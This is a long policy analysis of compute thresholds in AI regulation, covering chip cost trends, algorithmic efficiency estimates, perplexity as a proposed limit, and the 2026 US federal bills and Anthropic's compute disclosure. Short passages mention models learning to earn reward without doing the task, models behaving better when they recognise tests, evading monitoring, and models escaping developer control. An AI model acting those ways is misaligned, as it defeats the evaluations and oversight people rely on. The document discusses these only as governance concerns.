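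The decline won't be this smooth. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch uses purchase prices and the chips' advertised top speeds. A developer that rents chips may see a different trend, because rents depend on demand as well as on the hardware's performance.

The cost of reaching a legal threshold could fall faster than the table suggests. Switching to 8-bit numbers roughly halves that cost, but Epoch's measure leaves out this saving because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation.

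### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. In their median forecast, the number of new models that qualify each year stays nearly flat, at 14 to 16, from 2025 to 2028. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought the EU should single out for scrutiny.

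The number of models above a relative threshold stays level because the threshold rises with the largest training run. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, the largest run uses 10^26 operations, and 15 developers each have one model between 10^25 and 10^26. If every developer uses four times as much compute a year later, the largest run is 4 x 10^26, the threshold is 4 x 10^25, and the same 15 developers are above it. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover those 15 and also every developer whose model was between 2.5 x 10^24 and 10^25 the year before.

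The number of models a relative threshold captures each year stays level if the gap between the leaders and the rest stays about the same, which Kumar and Manning assume largely from past years. Epoch treats the gap as uncertain. Its median scenario has 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, but its other scenarios have three and 56. A relative threshold would cover almost no other company if one pulled far ahead, and dozens if many caught up. Even at a steady 15 new models a year, the total would reach 60 after four years unless older models drop out.

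A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run can also rise suddenly. By Epoch's estimates, the largest run before February 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 x 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 x 10^24. The release of Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 x 10^25. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, 19 are below the higher threshold, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same month as Grok-3.

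When the threshold depends on the largest training run to date, a rival's release can free a developer from its duties but can't impose new ones, because the record can only grow. The developer may then have paid for safety work that the law no longer requires. A greater risk is that the record turns out to be smaller than people thought, which would lower the threshold and suddenly cover models that had been safely below it. Setting the threshold once a year, from the previous year's largest run, would prevent most of these surprises.

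Corrections are likely while the regulator relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI labels a figure "Confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three, "Likely" within ten and "Speculative" within 30, and any error in the estimate for the largest run changes the threshold by the same factor. A regulator could require developers to report their totals in confidence, but because the threshold is a tenth of the largest total, publishing it would reveal that total. Rounding the threshold would help a little. A threshold based on rank would be less sensitive to errors. Epoch defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, and one wrong estimate barely moves the tenth place. But the regulator would need data on at least ten runs instead of one.

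The more serious objection is that a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous after another company trains a bigger one. If the record for training compute grows fivefold a year, a model the size of today's largest would fall below a tenth of the record after about 17 months. Any company could then train a new model of that size without triggering the duties, and with better algorithms it would probably be more capable than the original. A relative threshold is defensible if society has by then developed defences against whatever the first such model could do, but the formula exempts new models of that size whether or not those defences exist.

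A fixed threshold, by contrast, keeps covering models long after evaluators have learned that models of that size pose little danger. How much this matters depends on the duty it triggers. Regulators can manage the paperwork for 300 notifications, but 300 expert assessments would overwhelm most of them. This suggests using a fixed threshold for notification and a relative one for full examination, while letting regulators add any older or smaller model that proves dangerous.

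## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Cheaper chips push more models over a fixed threshold, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. An ability that once appeared only above the threshold therefore starts to appear below it. The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about one year by the fastest estimates and about three years by the slowest.

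### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets per unit of training compute. To measure it, researchers pick a level of performance and work out how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If developers needed 10^24 operations one year and 5 x 10^23 the next, efficiency doubled. Developers rarely retrain old models with new methods, so researchers usually fit a curve to many published models and attribute to algorithms any improvement that isn't due to added compute. That remainder also includes gains from better training data.

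For years the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231. Their measure of performance was how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. They started from a scaling law:

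loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for a little more every year, and found the growth rate that best fit the data. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

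This estimate covers only pre-training, and a model can be good at predicting Wikipedia without being good at much else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability on tests instead. Most tests are useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers both old and new models. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale, using 1,324 scores and this formula:

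score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents.

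The next step relates ability to training compute, F:

C = k ln(F) + b

The slope, k, is how much ability rises with the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Models in one family are trained the same way and differ mainly in size, so b stays the same and k can be estimated by comparing them. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

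The sixfold figure is a reasonable central guess, but the uncertainty runs from no gain at all to 50-fold a year. Most of it comes from the slope, which Ho and colleagues could estimate for only three model families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The first two Llama generations give about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20-fold, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

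They also calculated a gain of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, for the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not those were the most capable. This figure gets less attention than the sixfold one, but it is probably more relevant to what a threshold misses, since a dangerous model below the threshold would most likely come from an unusually efficient developer.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

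Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. A full modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Adding published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total gain to about 76-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

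Scale explains much of the gap. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the LSTM grows as runs get larger. In the experiments, it grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to runs of 1.3 x 10^22 operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain averages about 2.1-fold a year.

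They conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones, where "small" means something like 10^15 or 10^16 operations. If the savings only come with scale, a hobbyist can't use them to reach dangerous abilities with little compute. The finding is much weaker protection against a company training just below 10^25 operations. A start-up that spends $1.4 million on H100 time at $2 an hour can perform 10^24, almost 80 times the scale at which the 3,360-fold gain applies.

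The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The work also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or any method introduced after 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. An extreme version of scale-dependent progress would be:

ability = min(A, T) x T

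Better algorithms may raise ability more when training compute is larger. In an illustrative case, raising algorithm quality from 20 to 40 leaves ability at 100 when training compute is 10, but doubles it from 800 to 1,600 when training compute is 40. The alternative explanation for larger gains at high compute is that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning ever larger runs. If so, developers who expected to stay at 10^24 operations might focus on methods that work well at that scale, and past data would understate what they could achieve.

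### Three years of efficiency gains

Suppose an ability took 10^26 operations in 2023. The table shows how much compute it would take later if that amount fell 2.1-fold, threefold, sixfold or ninefold a year. The 2.1-fold rate is from Gundlach and colleagues, threefold approximates halving every eight months, and the sixfold and ninefold rates are from 2025.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
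|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4.8 x 10^25 | 2.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 37 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^23 | 15 months |
| Ninefold | 1.1 x 10^25 | 1.2 x 10^24 | 1.4 x 10^23 | 13 months |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year, an ability that needed exactly the American threshold's compute in 2023 would need less than the EU's lower threshold by 2026. The cost falls faster than the compute because chips also improve. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, matching the ability of a $139 million training run would cost about $1.6 million three years later if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or about $190,000 if it falls sixfold.

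The best real test starts from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 x 10^25 operations to train. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, matching GPT-4 in December 2024, 21 months later, should have taken about 3.1 x 10^24 operations. If it falls sixfold a year, the figure is 9 x 10^23. Two models released that month used close to these amounts. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 x 10^24 operations. Microsoft trained Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, on about ten trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 x 10^23.

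Whether they match GPT-4 depends on the measure. Epoch AI publishes an index that uses the same method as the 2025 paper, on a different scale:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 x 10^25 (estimate) | 125.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 x 10^25 | 127.7 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8.4 x 10^23 | 130.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 x 10^26 (estimate) | 138.7 |
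| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.3 x 10^24 | 136.5 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 x 10^24 | 140.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores clearly higher than GPT-4, which suggests that efficiency had improved faster than threefold a year, although the score belongs to an update with more post-training than the December release. Phi-4 fits the sixfold rate less convincingly, because its range on the index overlaps heavily with GPT-4's. Microsoft also trained it largely on text written by other models, so the figure for its own training compute understates the compute behind it.

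Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the most awkward case for a fixed threshold. It scored about the same as Grok 3, which exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it falls below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1/150 of Grok 3's compute. It came out five months after Grok 3. No estimate of yearly progress is nearly that fast, so most of the difference in compute must come from differences between the developers.

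There are fewer published totals for 2026. Training Trinity Large, the open-weight model described earlier, took about 1.3 x 10^24 operations, well under half of Kimi K2's total. Developers are therefore still training large open models with far less compute than either threshold, though the training total alone doesn't show how capable Trinity Large is.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

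All these comparisons use a single compute total for each model, and that total has become a worse guide to ability as developers have found other ways to improve models.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI got a better model from less training compute by concentrating on post-training for a smaller model. Epoch's Josh You, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI considered the huge GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite another Epoch estimate that switching to reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

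The EU and California both count operations used for reinforcement learning and pre-training equally toward their thresholds, although reinforcement learning has recently added much more ability per operation. That advantage may shrink as developers scale up reinforcement learning too.

A distilled model learns from a stronger model's answers, so it also benefits from the compute spent on that stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason, so the compute needed by a company that can use distillation can fall faster than the sixfold rate. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it explains how an ability spreads better than how it first appears.

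*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's threshold, the 2023 American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all attach duties to training compute, not inference compute. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The paper gives no measurements for this example, so it is best read as an illustration.

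Inference on a single task takes little compute compared with training. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 x 10^10 operations per token. A thousand attempts at one problem, with 10,000 tokens each, would take 7.4 x 10^17 operations, less than a four-millionth of what DeepSeek used for training. Someone who wants one working cyberattack can easily get that much compute. A company serving millions of customers can't give every question a thousand attempts, so an ability that depends on heavy inference spreads more slowly than one built into the model.

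Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference during use undermines governance through training thresholds. He found the effects harder to predict when developers use the extra inference internally to produce answers from which the next model learns. A threshold may still capture some of this internal compute, since the EU's count includes the generation of private training data.

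Regulators could put duties on inference instead. Ansari rates twenty ways to do this, such as monitoring and verifying how people use models, and finds that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Most depend on the cooperation of the company running the model and become much less effective once people can download the weights. None is adequate against a state that runs its own models. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen. A developer could also exploit these gaps deliberately to avoid a threshold, which is a good reason to let regulators designate models individually.

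### AI that speeds up AI research

The efficiency estimates cover years when people did nearly all the research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published evidence from inside Anthropic that this had changed. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports their conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that Anthropic was using AI to improve AI.

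*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed parts of the report that it considered commercially sensitive or useful to rivals. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

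METR measured how fast ability grew, not algorithmic efficiency, so its figure can't be used directly in the table above. If efficiency gains did come twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold and a sixfold gain 36-fold. The compute needed for a given ability would then fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about 13 months at the ninefold rate, or 8 months at the 36-fold rate. The EU's procedure for changing its threshold allows up to six months for objections alone.

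### Why the largest developers still tend to be first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms help companies with a lot of compute as well as those with little. They distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets every developer reach more ability with the compute it already has. The developers that spend the most on compute therefore tend to discover new abilities first, and others reach them later.

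Suppose one company trains with 10^26 operations and another with 10^25, and both become six times as efficient over a year. The smaller company can now do what would have taken 6 x 10^25 operations before, which is still less than the larger company started with. It reaches the larger company's starting point after about 15 months, but by then the larger company has also become ten times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year instead, the delay is about 25 months. Gundlach and colleagues' results would imply a longer delay if the newest methods work best in the largest runs.

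On this view, a threshold near the frontier still serves its most important purpose, which is to alert regulators to a dangerous ability before it spreads. They then have a year or two to prepare defences. This delay is shorter when algorithms improve faster, though, and it exists only if the leading developers turn their extra compute into extra ability, which Grok 3 and Kimi K2 show does not always happen. The threshold must also be low enough to cover the leading developers, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models casts doubt on whether 10^26 is low enough.

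### Perplexity as a replacement for compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that reflects algorithmic progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws. A better pre-training method gives a lower loss for the same compute, so a limit on perplexity would apply to an efficient small run as well as an inefficient large one.

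OpenAI published results measured on its internal code, where log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. A later model at 0.76, or 47%, began to produce major results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear next.

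Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit that none will cross until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit or a date. Pachocki wants the agreement partly because he thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its 2026 scores mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation.

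The biggest weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity misses everything after pre-training. In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the comparison that supports this. The ability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index:

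| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Loss also failed to track ability at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's pre-training score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, Mowshowitz adds in thezvi, so perplexity would have recorded very little of the progress made in that time.

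Kaplan also worries that developers could game the score, and that a limit on pre-training alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to earn reward without doing the task. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, its larger pre-trained models showed less misaligned behaviour than smaller ones. That is a reason to hesitate before restricting pre-training, although some models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

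Comparing companies is also difficult, but this problem looks easier to solve. Models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's data and token system, and reported 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a model divides it. Companies would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

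No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability, so an error of 0.01 in setting a legal limit on perplexity would matter more each year.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including ability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These deal with reinforcement learning much better than perplexity does. But most of them need a trained model, while a developer can estimate compute before training starts, a feature Heim and Koessler valued.

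## The 2026 dispute over a federal threshold

Congress is trying to write a compute threshold into federal law, while the companies that train the largest models mostly keep their compute totals secret. Two bills, one from 2025 and one from 2026, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the 2023 executive order did. In October 2026, the press reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft with a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this was far below the frontier. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

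### Two bills that start at 10^26

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. This would protect developers from an official suddenly redefining the category, but would make the threshold about as slow to change as any other law.

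The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Like California's SB 53, it counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

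| Tier | Company-size test over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
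| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess safety continuously |

Developers have to meet both the revenue and the spending conditions to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $12 billion over three years but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. SB 53 has much the same gap for well-funded laboratories without products.

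The lowest tier has no test of company size, so a start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report on it. Few start-ups can train such a model today, because a run of that size costs about $139 million in chip time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which, unlike the lowest tier, set a revenue threshold for frontier developers.

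The FRONTIER Act would fix one defect in SB 53 by making any loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the models involved had been trained using more than 10^26 operations.

The power to update the threshold is much less satisfactory. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold and the dollar amounts but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Under the House bill, the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in both algorithms and hardware, and choose the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold,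 which the Under Secretary could not do.

Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take about a ninth of that by the first review, two years later. The Under Secretary could leave the threshold unchanged but could not lower it to account for this.

The restriction protects small companies from an official who wants to cover more of them, but it falls short of the arrangement described in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Under that arrangement, Congress writes a threshold into the statute and an agency adds a more technical definition that it can update.

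A mistake in the federal threshold would be harder to correct because the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The clause could make it difficult for California to adopt the stricter reporting rules it proposed in November. Whether states could still regulate models below 10^26 may depend on how courts read the word "frontier" in the clause.

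LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risks.

### Anthropic's draft and the company-size test

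Anthropic published a proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law-firm note, explains that a developer would have to meet two conditions before the rules applied to it. It must train very large models, and its yearly AI revenue must exceed $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research must exceed $1 billion. The framework would therefore cover the laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned almost nothing, provided it trained a very large model.

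On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, to lawmakers. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the two congressional bills.

Published accounts leave it unclear whether the draft keeps the company-size test. Baker Botts discusses the draft's duties for "covered developers" but attributes the $500 million and $1 billion figures only to the June framework. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals (carried by CNA as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework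 into legislative language (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Both statements suggest that the test survived, but neither proves it, because Cimino also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted and that parts of it would change.

Anthropic's draft has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act but isn't stricter overall. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a model suspended, initially for up to 45 days, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington for a suspension. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

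Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says the power to make detailed rules is very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost non-existent in the draft. If that also applies to the compute threshold, only Congress could change it from 10^25, and the draft would share the main weakness of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, though with a lower threshold.

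### Sacks's objection

Sacks responded the day after the Politico report with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He addressed the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models, which would put those models near 10²⁷ operations. He argued that safety rules would cost smaller developers proportionally more and so give the best-funded laboratories an advantage.

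The argument about costs is sound but limited. If compliance cost every developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would add 36% to the roughly $14 million in chip time for a run of 10^25 operations, but less than 4% for a run of 10^26. The extra burden would be smaller for any start-up that sells in Europe, because the EU already imposes duties on models above 10^25.

Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the next few years. The models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers, and many of the models that Kumar and Manning expect above that level by the end of 2028 will come from companies with several each. But the number of companies will keep growing, and Sacks was describing what would happen "eventually".

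The figure of 10^27 was doubtful even before Anthropic disclosed anything. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 x 10^26 operations, or 50 times the proposed threshold. This was a record rather than a typical total for a leading model. Larger secret runs may well exist, but Sacks's estimate was no better documented than the ones he meant it to correct.

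### The December disclosure

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), two of Anthropic's co-founders, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家 adds that many took far fewer. Kaplan included the disclosure in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on perplexity.

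The disclosure weakens the claim that 10^25 operations is 100 times below the frontier, because a frontier-advancing model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold. The disclosure doesn't rule out runs of 10^27 at Anthropic or other companies. But if the leading models range from below 10^26 to around 10^27, no single number of operations marks the frontier, and a threshold near the top of that range would exempt the most efficient developers.

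The bills that start at 10^26 have this problem now, as SB 53 does. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below that threshold, however capable it was, and the Commerce Secretary couldn't use the emergency power to suspend the model.

Epoch AI had estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and had warned that very capable models could fall below existing thresholds as developers did more of this training. Anthropic's 2026 models seem to have done so, although Faisal, in describing the disclosure, credits algorithmic progress in general.

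Anthropic published no figure for any individual model, so it is hard to tell how much the disclosure proves. "Most" could mean slightly over half or all but one, and "fewer than 10^26" could mean 9 x 10^25 or 10^24. Anthropic also sells models in several sizes, from the small Haiku to the large Fable. The small ones would probably be under 10^26 anyway, so the useful information is that some frontier-advancing models were too.

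The disclosure also concerns released models. Faisal notes that the best result on Anthropic's published loss curve belongs to a system the company uses only internally. The disclosure gives no upper bound on the compute that system took. A model distilled from such a system could also have a low compute total of its own.

An earlier statement makes the disclosure more plausible. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys about 2.2 x 10^25 operations, which would put the model above Anthropic's proposed threshold and well below the one in the congressional bills. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, but its 2026 models could use four times this estimated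 compute and still be under 10^26.

### Who gains from each number

Anthropic is the only source for its training totals, and it has an interest in how people use them. The disclosure came four days after Sacks's second attack and supports Anthropic's proposed threshold against both Sacks and the rival bills. Training good models with little compute also makes the company look skilful to customers and investors.

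However, if Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid duties, it would do better to support a threshold of 10^26, which would exempt most of its recent models. Its proposed 10^25 would probably cover many more of them. Because the proposal goes against the company's narrow interest, its disclosure is somewhat more credible, though it would be more convincing if an outside auditor had confirmed the totals.

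The rest of the draft more clearly serves Anthropic's interests. In June 2026, US export controls forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Its draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to suspend a model, and any suspension would require a judge's approval. It would also override some state laws. Bullock's more charitable reason for limiting emergency powers is that a president could abuse them against a company the president disliked. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

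Sacks has interests too. Venture capitalists own shares in the kind of company that a low threshold might cover, and they benefit if those companies avoid compliance costs.

### Whether a size test protects start-ups

Whether the AEGIS draft keeps the framework's company-size test matters more to start-ups than whether the compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. Keeping the test would largely answer Sacks's objection for now. A start-up with $30 million in AI revenue could spend $14 million on a run of 10^25 operations and have no duties under the framework, because it would still be far below both $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending. Without the test, the same start-up would be covered as soon as it crossed 10^25, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

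The protection weakens as companies grow. If the start-up's AI revenue tripled every year, it would pass $500 million during the third year and reach $810 million by the end of it. By then cheaper chips would have cut the cost of a run of 10^25 operations to about $4.2 million, which almost any company with that much revenue could afford. The compute threshold would therefore exclude very few large AI companies, and coverage would almost always depend on the size test.

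A company with $810 million in revenue can pay for safety tests, so the complaint about crushing start-ups no longer applies. A better complaint is that the law would cover many medium-sized companies whose models were well behind the best. How many it covered would depend heavily on the definition of AI revenue. If an established software company adds an AI assistant to its main product, a broad definition might count all the product's sales as AI revenue. Many firms could then pass $500 million without being serious AI developers, and Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley would look less exaggerated.

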